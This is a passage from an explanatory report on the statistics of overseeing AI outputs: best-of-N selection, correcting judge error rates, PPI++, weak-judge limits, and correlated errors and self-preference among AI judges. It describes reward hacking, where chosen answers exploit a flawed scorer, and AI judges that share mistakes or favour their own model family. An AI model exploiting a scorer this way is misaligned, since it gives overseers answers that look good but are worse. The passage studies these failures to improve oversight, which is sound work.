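Real scores only roughly fit this picture. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model to rate 8,192 answers to each of four prompts. The ratings leaned towards low values instead of following a normal curve. When they varied the scorer's training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further improvement needs many times more data. They used the large reward model in place of human judgement throughout and haven't yet tested the result with people.

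Whether choosing the highest-scoring output works better than relying on accept-or-reject verdicts depends on how accurate the scorer is at the top of its range. Iyengar tested a score that combines several weak verifiers. On one set of mathematics problems, picking the top-scoring answer from between 4 and 64 candidates gave the right answer 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that AI judges accepted. On difficult science questions, the top-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, worse than a single call to one of the judges (46–49%).

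### When more candidates make the result worse

In the normal model, more candidates always help, if only a little. Gao and colleagues found that in practice they can make the chosen answer worse. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used the ratings of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller scorers on its ratings, then used them to pick the best of up to 60,000 answers. As the number of candidates grew, the small scorers' top score kept rising, but the true quality of the chosen answer rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*.

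For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues describe the gain in true quality as

gain = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d*² = ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*.

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's typical ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the scorer. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger scorers had a smaller *β*, so quality fell more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 candidates and then confirmed its prediction for 60,000, though this increases *d* only from 2.4 to 3.2.

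They think the main cause is that a scorer is less reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the scorer may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates favors the answers that the scorer overrates.

A rare scoring mistake is enough to produce the rise and fall. Suppose the scorer has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, except that one candidate in 1,000 contains something that earns it the top score despite its average quality. The chance of getting at least one such candidate is 1% with 10 candidates, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. The expected gain is about 0.76 with 10 candidates, 1.13 with 100 and 0.60 with 1,000, so 1,000 candidates are worse than 10. On a random sample of outputs, this scorer would look almost exactly as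 good as one without the flaw.

A flawed scorer doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting by it does no damage. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the answers that end up on top. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality under best-of-N changes direction at most once as *N* grows. It can keep improving, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. Their abstract describes the rise and fall as inevitable, which is a stronger claim than this result supports, since quality can also improve steadily.

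The simplest remedy is for an overseer with some reliable ratings to look for the best *N* and stop there, which works because there is at most one turning point. According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen *N* is optimal if the aim is to beat the model's usual answer as often as possible. The paper also proposes a version that is safe to use with a larger *N*. Its basic form picks at random among the answers that score above a cut-off, so one inflated score can't decide the outcome.

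*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual answers, and reports that results then keep improving as *N* grows. A third approach picks at random, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on AI models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions. In one setting the gains were modest, with the share of tasks completed safely rising from 48.7% to 53.0% and safety violations falling from 7.8% to 5.2%. No single degree of randomness was best for both measures in every setting.

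### Verifiers that accept nothing wrong

A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal mathematical proof only if every step follows. Its *φ* is zero, so every accepted candidate is right and the ceiling is 100%. The success formula reduces to 1 − (1 − *τp*)ᴺ, which keeps rising with *N* as long as the model has some chance of finding a proof that the checker accepts.

The difference is greatest on hard tasks. Suppose only one attempt in 100 is right and the verifier accepts 90% of right attempts. With a proof checker, which accepts no wrong attempts, 500 attempts are enough to succeed 99% of the time. With a verifier that also accepts 20% of wrong attempts, the success rate never exceeds about 4%, however many attempts are made. If the verifier accepts only 1% of wrong attempts, the limit is still 48%.

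Rejecting right answers matters much less here, because the overseer can generate more until one passes. Stroebl and colleagues note one possible exception, a task on which the checker rejects every right solution, but they don't know whether this happens in practice. The more serious limitation is that most kinds of work have no such checker, only software tests or AI judges that accept some wrong answers. Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a given formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement expresses the original question.

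## Judging a whole system from many reviewed outputs

Estimating how often a system fails can help people decide what to do with the whole system, even when nobody blocks any outputs. For example, a bank can keep its chatbot, restrict it to simple questions or switch it off, depending on how often it is wrong. To estimate that rate, the bank needs to have a random sample of conversations reviewed and allow for the reviewer's mistakes.

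### Correcting the flag rate

The flag rate, 6.7% in the running example, includes both correct flags and false alarms:

flag rate = *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*.

An overseer who knows *t* and *f* can solve this for the base rate:

*b* = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave this correction for medical tests, where the share of positive results is a poor estimate of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies the same correction to AI judges. In the running example, the corrected estimate of the defect rate is 0.017/0.85, or 2.0%. With this reviewer, the raw flag rate is too high when fewer than a third of the outputs are defective, and too low when more are.

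The correction depends on how accurately the overseer knows the reviewer's error rates. If the specificity is really 94% instead of 95%, the same flags imply that 0.8% of outputs are defective, and if it is 96%, they imply 3.1%. A one-point error in the sensitivity barely changes the result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a related method. When failures are rare, a wrong assumption about the false-alarm rate causes most of the error in the estimate, and reviewing more outputs doesn't remove it. At a base rate of 2%, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate 49 times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity.

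The formula can give an impossible result, such as −0.6% if the reviewer flagged only 4.5% of outputs. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, warns that a negative result is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. Chance can also produce a negative result in a small sample. The formula gives no answer for a reviewer who flags good and defective outputs at the same rate, because the denominator is zero.

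### What more reviews can't fix

To measure *t* and *f*, the overseer needs some outputs with *trusted labels*, verdicts that can be taken as correct, such as those of a careful expert. The reviewer judges the same outputs, and the overseer compares the two. This comparison has random error of its own. If *F* is the flag rate, *n* the number of outputs reviewed, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the numbers of good and defective outputs with trusted labels, the variance of the corrected estimate is roughly

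[*F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + (1 − *b*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *b*²*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁] / (*t* − *f*)².

Only the first term shrinks as the reviewer judges more outputs. The table gives the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, around the estimate of 2.0%. The last column assumes that the overseer measured the reviewer's accuracy on 1,000 good and 100 defective outputs.

| Outputs reviewed | Margin if *t* and *f* are known exactly | Margin if *t* and *f* are measured |
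|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | ±5.8 | ±6.0 |
| 1,000 | ±1.8 | ±2.4 |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 | ±1.7 |
| 100,000 | ±0.2 | ±1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±1.6 |

After the first few thousand reviews, the overseer gains more from measuring the reviewer's accuracy better than from adding reviews. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the estimate of the reviewer's false-alarm rate, so the extra trusted labels should go to good outputs, ideally about 36 for every defective one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends first labelling about ten good and ten defective outputs, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

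The paper also uses a simulation to show the effect of ignoring the reviewer's mistakes. The simulated judge recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, with 1,000 answers to judge and 200 trusted labels. The usual 95% confidence interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true value, while the interval corrected for the judge's mistakes contained it about 95% of the time.

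### Using the trusted labels directly

An overseer with 1,100 trusted labels could also estimate the defect rate without the reviewer. If the labels cover a random sample of the system's outputs, counting the defects among them gives a margin of ±0.8 points, half as wide as the correction's margin with unlimited reviews.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when the correction is better than a direct count. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, the correction is never better when the judge is right less than 85% of the time. At a defect rate of 2%, the judge must be right about 98% of the time. The paper tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges.

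A better approach is to start from the direct count and use the reviewer to adjust it. Suppose that experts check a random 500 outputs and find 14 defective, or 2.8%. The reviewer flags 9.0% of those 500 but only 6.7% of all outputs, so the sample probably contains more defects than usual. The overseer should lower the estimate, but not by the full 2.3 points, because most flags are false alarms. The method, called *PPI++* (PPI stands for prediction-powered inference), calculates

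estimate = defect rate in the sample + *λ* × (flag rate overall − flag rate in the sample).

The weight *λ* depends on how closely the reviewer's verdicts follow the truth. Here it is about 0.25, and the estimate falls to 2.2%. If the verdicts carry no information about the truth, *λ* is zero and the estimate is the same as the direct count, so with enough data PPI++ is never less precise than counting.

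Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no verdicts in large samples, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be, and more precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction. They compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using the human votes for a random tenth of the comparisons and an AI judge for the rest. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27–30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76–96 points wide with Rogan and Gladen's correction, which is too wide to be useful.

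The AI judges contributed very little even to PPI++, the better method, because they were not much better than chance. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 human votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give an interval about 24–26 points wide.

### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

How many trusted labels could an AI judge save if its verdicts were free and unlimited? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit for judges that are no more accurate than the system they evaluate. They assume the following:

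- Each output is either right or wrong, and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on it.
- The overseer has trusted labels for a random sample of outputs, and judge verdicts for these and any number of others.
- The estimate has to be right on average whatever the judge's error rates are, and the overseer knows nothing about those rates beyond what the data show.
- The judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the system's outputs are.

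From the first three assumptions, Dorner and colleagues show that no method can be more precise than PPI++. Its advantage depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge can multiply the effective number of trusted labels by at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²).

The fourth assumption implies that *ρ*² is at most one half, so this factor is at most two. An overseer who would need 1,000 trusted labels without the judge therefore needs at least 500 with it.

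The reason is easiest to see when defects are rare. If 200 of 10,000 outputs are defective, a judge no more accurate than the system makes at least 200 mistakes. At best, it flags all 200 defects and 200 good outputs, so half its flags are wrong and the factor is 1.96. If it misses 100 defects and raises 100 false alarms, the factor is 1.32. The ordinary reviewer in the running example is right 94.9% of the time, less often than the system at 98%, so the limit applies, and the factor is 1.29.

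A judge can agree with experts at a high rate without reducing the number of trusted labels an overseer needs. In the running example, a judge that flags a random 2% of outputs agrees with the truth 96% of the time and reports the right defect rate. But its verdicts carry no information about which outputs are defective, and an overseer who didn't already know that the reported rate was right would need as many trusted labels to check it as to estimate the rate without the judge.

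In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for several AI judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot answers. The factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. It was often well below two on MMLU, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged.

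They also let a judge, Llama 3.1 405B, give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. This helped in every case, but the factor stayed below two for models about as good as the judge or better. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge.

The theorem doesn't cover judges that are better at judging than the system is at the task. Such a judge can reduce the labelling needed by more, which may happen when checking an answer is much easier than finding it or when there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the system, the upper limit on the reduction rises from a factor of two to a factor of 20. The theorem also assumes that the overseer picks the outputs to label purely at random. Choosing a set number from each of several groups can do somewhat better, although in Dorner and colleagues'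 tests it rarely gained more than a factor of two over the same sampling without a judge.

An overseer can also accept an estimate that is slightly wrong on average if it varies less. Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but allow only error rates that are plausible given the trusted labels. On data about toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when trusted labels were scarce, but the method still needs experts to provide some.

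### Comparing two systems

An overseer choosing between two systems may need to know only which has the lower defect rate. The judge's errors cancel out in that comparison if they are the same on average for both systems, but judges often favour one system over another. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can even reverse the ranking. If a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, a better system loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. When they used Llama 3 70B, which is right 79% of the time on MMLU, to judge the ten best models on that test, the order changed substantially.

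Even a judge that is right 95% of the time on each of two systems is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 10 percentage points. Leading models often differ by only a few.

If the overseer corrects each system's score, they have to decide whether to measure the judge's error rates separately for each system. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an argument for measuring them once. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every system, Rogan and Gladen's correction works even when the new system has a very different defect rate from the outputs used to measure the judge. PPI++ lacks this advantage because it needs trusted labels for the new system's own outputs.

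In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the shortcut on answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to maths and biology questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---:|---:|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
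| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. This was worse than making no correction. The judge was much better at telling right from wrong answers by Qwen than by Gemma, and the correction magnified this difference. The correction divides by *Youden's J*, a measure of the judge's quality equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so any mismatch between the systems causes a larger error when *J* is small. In biology, *J* was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.85 for the reviewer in the running example. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and its interval missed the true value.

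Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system, and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. If *J* is low or differs between the systems, the overseer should make a weaker claim instead of looking for a method that gives a clearer answer. These checks won't catch every problem. In maths, the difference in *J* was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind, although the two systems were almost tied. Measuring *J* also requires trusted labels for each system, which removes much of the shortcut's intended saving.

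Measuring the judge only once is therefore risky without evidence that it treats both systems alike. Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs pass the same tests more often than weaker models' do, which is a reason to expect the judge to treat the systems differently. The risk is greatest when an overseer replaces a system with a better one, which is also when this shortcut is most tempting.

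### Deciding whether to keep a system running

An overseer often doesn't need a precise estimate of the defect rate. In the running example, each good output lost by stopping the system counts as a loss of 10, the same as blocking a good output. So if the overseer can't review every output, running the system is worthwhile only if fewer than 9.1% of its outputs are defective, which is also the threshold for acting on a flag.

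Suppose there is a 90% chance that the defect rate is 2% and a 10% chance that it is 20%, perhaps because of a recent update. Over the next 10,000 outputs, running the system instead of stopping it gains 78,000 if the rate is 2% and loses 120,000 if it is 20%. Without more information, the overseer should keep it running, since the expected gain is 58,200. Finding out the rate first would let the overseer avoid the 10% chance of losing 120,000, so it is worth up to 12,000.

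A hundred reviews cost 50. The ordinary reviewer would flag about 7 of the 100 outputs if the defect rate is 2% and about 22 if it is 20%. The best rule is to stop the system if the reviewer flags 15 or more. This rule would stop a system with a 2% defect rate about 0.3% of the time and leave one with a 20% rate running about 3% of the time. After subtracting the losses from these mistakes and the cost of the reviews, the overseer gains about 11,400 on average. Screening all 10,000 outputs at a 2% defect rate gains less, 8,100, and takes a hundred times as many reviews.

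According to the earlier table, 100 reviews leave a margin of about ±6 points around an estimate of 2%. That margin is far too wide to tell 2% from 3%, but the overseer only has to tell 2% from 20%. A second hundred reviews could add at most about 500 to the gain. If the two possible rates were 2% and 8%, no number of reviews would be worth doing, because the overseer should keep the system running in both cases.

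The rule still requires knowing how accurate the reviewer is. If the false-alarm rate were 15% instead of 5%, a system with a 2% defect rate would produce about 16 or 17 flags, and the overseer would probably stop it unnecessarily. Checking the flagged outputs by hand before stopping the system would take little effort and would show that most of them were false alarms. The gain also depends on defects occurring independently and on someone being able to stop the system.

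### When the reviewer finds no defects

If 300 outputs contain no defects, the defect rate may still be above zero. With a defect rate of *b*, the chance of seeing none in *n* outputs is (1 − *b*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *b* is about 3/*n*, so the overseer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 outputs. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this *rule of three* to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication, provided they have at least about 30 cases.

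The rule assumes that the reviewer would have noticed every defect. If they notice only a share *t* of defects, the limit rises to 3/(*nt*). For 300 outputs, the limit is 1.1% if the reviewer catches 90% of defects and 5% if they catch 20%, which is roughly the share caught by the production judge in *Catching One in Five*. If reviewers also raise false alarms, "no defects" has to mean that someone checked the flags and found them all wrong. The limit is also too low if outputs tend to fail together, because 300 such outputs provide less evidence than 300 independent ones.

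*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several upper limits makes the result more and more pessimistic. For example, suppose an overseer checks the same 300 outputs for ten kinds of defect and finds none. The upper limit for each kind is 1%, and adding the ten limits gives 10%. But the outputs contain no defects of any kind, so the limit for all ten together is still 1%.

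*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit as a precaution can backfire when a decision depends on it. It recommends combining the data with everything already known and using the full range of likely values. Suppose that, instead of counting flags, the overseer deciding whether to stop the system has experts check 20 outputs, and they find no defects. The 95% upper limit is about 14%, which is above 9.1%, so an overseer relying on the limit would stop the system. But the chance that the defect rate is 20% has fallen from 10% to about 0.2%, so the system should keep running.

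## When outputs or reviewers share the same errors

Two events are *independent* if the chance that both happen is the product of their separate chances, so knowing whether one happened doesn't change the chance of the other. If 2% of a system's outputs are defective and the defects are independent, the chance that two given outputs are both defective is 0.04%.

Independence between reviewers has to be defined separately for defective and good outputs, because two good reviewers will often agree simply by both being right. Their errors are independent if the chance that both miss a defect is the product of their miss rates, and the chance that both flag a good output is the product of their false alarm rates. Two ordinary reviewers from the running example each miss 10% of defects, so if their errors are independent, both miss 1% (10% × 10%). If they miss exactly the same defects, both miss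 10%, and the second reviewer catches no additional defects.

When a system's outputs tend to fail together, an overseer learns less about the system from each additional output. Adding reviewers also gives the overseer less information about an output if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

### Outputs that fail together

A chatbot with an outdated refund policy in its instructions will give a wrong answer to everyone who asks about refunds. A hundred such answers tell the overseer little more about the system than one does. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *effective sample size*, the number of independent outputs that would give an equally precise estimate of the defect rate:

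effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Here *n* is the number of outputs, *m* is the number in each group, and *ρ* is the correlation between two outputs in the same group. The denominator is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of a group's total, because each output partly varies with the other *m* − 1.

If 10,000 outputs come in groups of 100 and *ρ* is 0.1, the denominator is 10.9 and the effective sample size is about 917. At a base rate of 2%, this correlation means that if one output in a group is defective, the chance of another being defective rises from 2% to 11.8%. Even with a perfect reviewer, the margin of error around the 2% estimate grows from ±0.3 to ±0.9 percentage points.

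An overseer who can review only 1,000 outputs should spread the reviews across groups. Reviewing ten outputs from each of the 100 groups gives about as much information as reviewing 526 independent outputs, while reviewing ten complete groups gives about as much as reviewing 92. Correlation between outputs matters for estimating how the system will perform in future. If the overseer only wants to know how many of these 10,000 outputs are defective, a perfect reviewer who checks them all will get the exact number even if the errors are correlated.

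Looking at what the outputs have in common helps to find the groups. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for benchmark questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Answers drawn independently from one model showed no detectable pattern. Such a pattern appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Benchmark questions don't represent long agent tasks well, but the result suggests checking for shared prompts and settings first.

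Adding a second model doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. Iyengar found that Gemma-7B tends to fail on the same mathematics problems as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates on each problem. Dividing the attempts between the two models added 1.6 percentage points of success, compared with the roughly 5 points it would have added if they had failed independently.

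Repeated flaws also have an advantage, because catching one copy can expose the rest. Suppose the 200 defects in the running example are copies of two flaws, 100 of each, and the reviewer checks a random 500 of the 10,000 outputs. If the defects were unrelated, the reviewer would catch about 9. With repeated flaws, the reviewer has a 99% chance of catching at least one copy of any given flaw. An overseer who then searches for the other copies could remove nearly all 200 defects.

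To do this, the overseer has to separate the real defects from about 25 false alarms, work out what caused them, and find the other copies. An outdated refund policy is easy to search for, but a subtle misreading of a contract may not be. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer misses defects at random. If a reviewer with 90% sensitivity instead always recognises nine kinds of flaw out of ten and never the tenth, the tenth kind gets through however many copies the reviewer sees.

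### When a majority is better than one reviewer

The case for using several reviewers goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's *jury theorem* of 1785. If each member of a group is right more than half the time and they err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty. For example, if each reviewer is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. If each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

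The theorem fails when reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose that one output in five fools every reviewer, and that each reviewer independently judges the rest correctly 87.5% of the time. Each reviewer is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is now right only 79% of the time, and adding more reviewers can't raise that above 80%.

The formula for effective sample size also works for reviewers if *n* and *m* are both the number of reviewers and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. In the example with the trap, *ρ* is 0.58, so the five reviewers are worth about 1.5 independent ones, but their majority is as accurate as that of three independent reviewers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also warns that the effective number describes how much independent information the votes contain and doesn't predict how accurate the majority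 will be.

Shared errors do the most damage when defects are rare and the overseer relies on agreement between reviewers. In Amin and colleagues' example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients, a patient with two independent positive results has an 83.1% chance of having the disease. That chance falls to 32% if the two sources' errors have a correlation of 0.1, and to 11% if the correlation is 0.5.

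Correlations among AI judges are often that high. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely better than the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, even after allowing for differences in item difficulty. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above about 2.6.

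When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Having the models reason step by step increased the correlation, and cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

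Ignoring shared errors can also lead an overseer to wrong conclusions about a whole system. Ten judges comparing two systems on 100 tasks produce 1,000 votes, but those votes are not independent. In repeated samples of this size, Hossain and colleagues found that one system looked significantly better in 79% of samples when every vote was treated as independent, but in only 52% when each task was treated as one observation.

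### Asking the verifier again

An overseer choosing among candidate answers might call a verifier several times on each candidate and accept it if it passes most of the calls. In Iyengar's model, each candidate has its own chance of passing a single call. A majority vote pushes that chance toward 0% or 100%. A candidate that passes 75% of single calls will almost always win a large vote, and one that passes 5% will almost always lose, whether or not they are correct.

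The ceiling on verified success, which is the share of accepted candidates that are right, can therefore go either way. Let *τ*ₖ and *φ*ₖ be the shares of right and wrong candidates that a majority of *k* calls accepts. Voting lowers the ceiling exactly when

*φ*ₖ/*φ*₁ > *τ*ₖ/*τ*₁,

that is, when it multiplies wrong acceptances by more than right ones.

In Iyengar's example, 40% of candidates are right. The verifier always accepts 90% of these and always rejects the other 10%, so repeated calls don't change the result for them. Of the wrong candidates, 60% pass 75% of calls, and the other 40% pass 5% of calls. A single call accepts 47% of wrong candidates, but a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%, so the ceiling falls from 0.561 to 0.500. If every right candidate instead passed 60% of calls, a majority vote over very many calls would accept all of them, and the ceiling would rise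 from 0.460 to 0.526 even though the vote would also accept more wrong candidates.

Iyengar then checked the condition on real verdicts from eight AI judges, with each call going to one of the eight at random. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the judges. Going from one call to nine increased wrong acceptances by 5.2% and right ones by 2.6%. This lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling hardly moved and success changed by at most 0.3 points, so the extra calls wasted money but did little harm. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine calls cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and slightly increased right ones, which raised success by 1.2 to 4.8 points. An overseer can test the judges on a few answers with trusted labels to find out which case applies.

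### How much AI models share their mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

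Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. The correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. The measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers don't count as disagreeing completely. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with others in its group from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

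Random guessing is too low a baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers attract almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated each wrong answer's appeal from the choices of other models. Even after this stricter correction, their 38 models shared more wrong answers than expected by chance. Models whose writing had fewer patterns in common, measured by how well their texts compressed together, also tended to share fewer errors. The relationship was weak, but it might help an overseer choose a second reviewer before any trusted labels are available.

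Hossain and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models. The judges had to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
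| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from three different companies, yet they shared more of their errors than the small models did. Adding small models to the leading three increased the independent information but made the majority vote less accurate. On a second benchmark, about safety, the mixed group did best, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Adding different reviewers therefore helps only if they are accurate enough.

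Mistakes in the benchmark's answer key could explain part of the high correlation, because every judge that gets a mislabeled question right appears to make the same error. Two independent judges who are each wrong 5% of the time would seem to have an error correlation of 0.33 if 3% of the labels were wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors made little difference, but they tested this on the weaker judges, whose mistakes are much more common. The same problem may exaggerate the link between capability and shared errors in the 2025 studies.

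Models also share errors outside these benchmarks. In one of the labelling tasks in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), two models both mislabelled, on average, 52% of the documents that either mislabelled, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models made rough numerical estimates. Each model's repeated answers to a question scattered almost independently around its own average, but different models' averages tended to be wrong in the same direction. Averaging more answers therefore reduces the scatter but not the shared error.

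### Judges that favour models like themselves

A judge that shares a model's mistaken belief will tend to mark answers based on that belief as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the smaller Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, answering 41% correctly compared with the Llama model's 51%. The researchers found a correlation and don't claim that similarity causes the higher marks.

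Kim and colleagues studied judges that mark an answer correct if it matches their own. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

A judge may also favour models from its own family because they write better answers, which is not bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated bias from answer quality by comparing how different judges treated the same model's answers. Judges from the model's own family supported it 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than judges from the other three families did. A simpler method compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for others. That method made Qwen look very biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were stronger. After correction, both favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Text from a judge's own family was also easier for it to predict,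 which statistically accounted for more than half of the effect.

These were older open-weight models, and results elsewhere vary. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding which model had written each answer did little to prevent it. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark whose tested models include Claude Opus 4.6, reports modest leniency towards the judge's own family, but this didn't substantially change how the models compared. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no family preference in its data after correcting for answer quality. An overseer therefore can't just subtract a standard amount of bias, but using a judge from another family is an easy precaution.

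### A human who has already read the AI's verdict

A person and an AI system probably have different blind spots, so a human is a promising second reviewer. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth four to six independent ones, while the nine models are worth just over two. But a person who reads the AI's verdict first may adopt it, and then the two verdicts are no longer independent.

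Suppose an AI checker and a human reviewer are each as accurate as the ordinary reviewer. The checker misses 20 of the 200 defects. A human who judges independently would catch 18 of those 20, but one who adopts the checker's verdict half the time would catch only 9. If both flag an output, the chance that it is defective is 87% when they judge independently, 40% when the human adopts half the checker's verdicts, and 27% when the human adopts them all, which is the same as when the checker flags an output alone.

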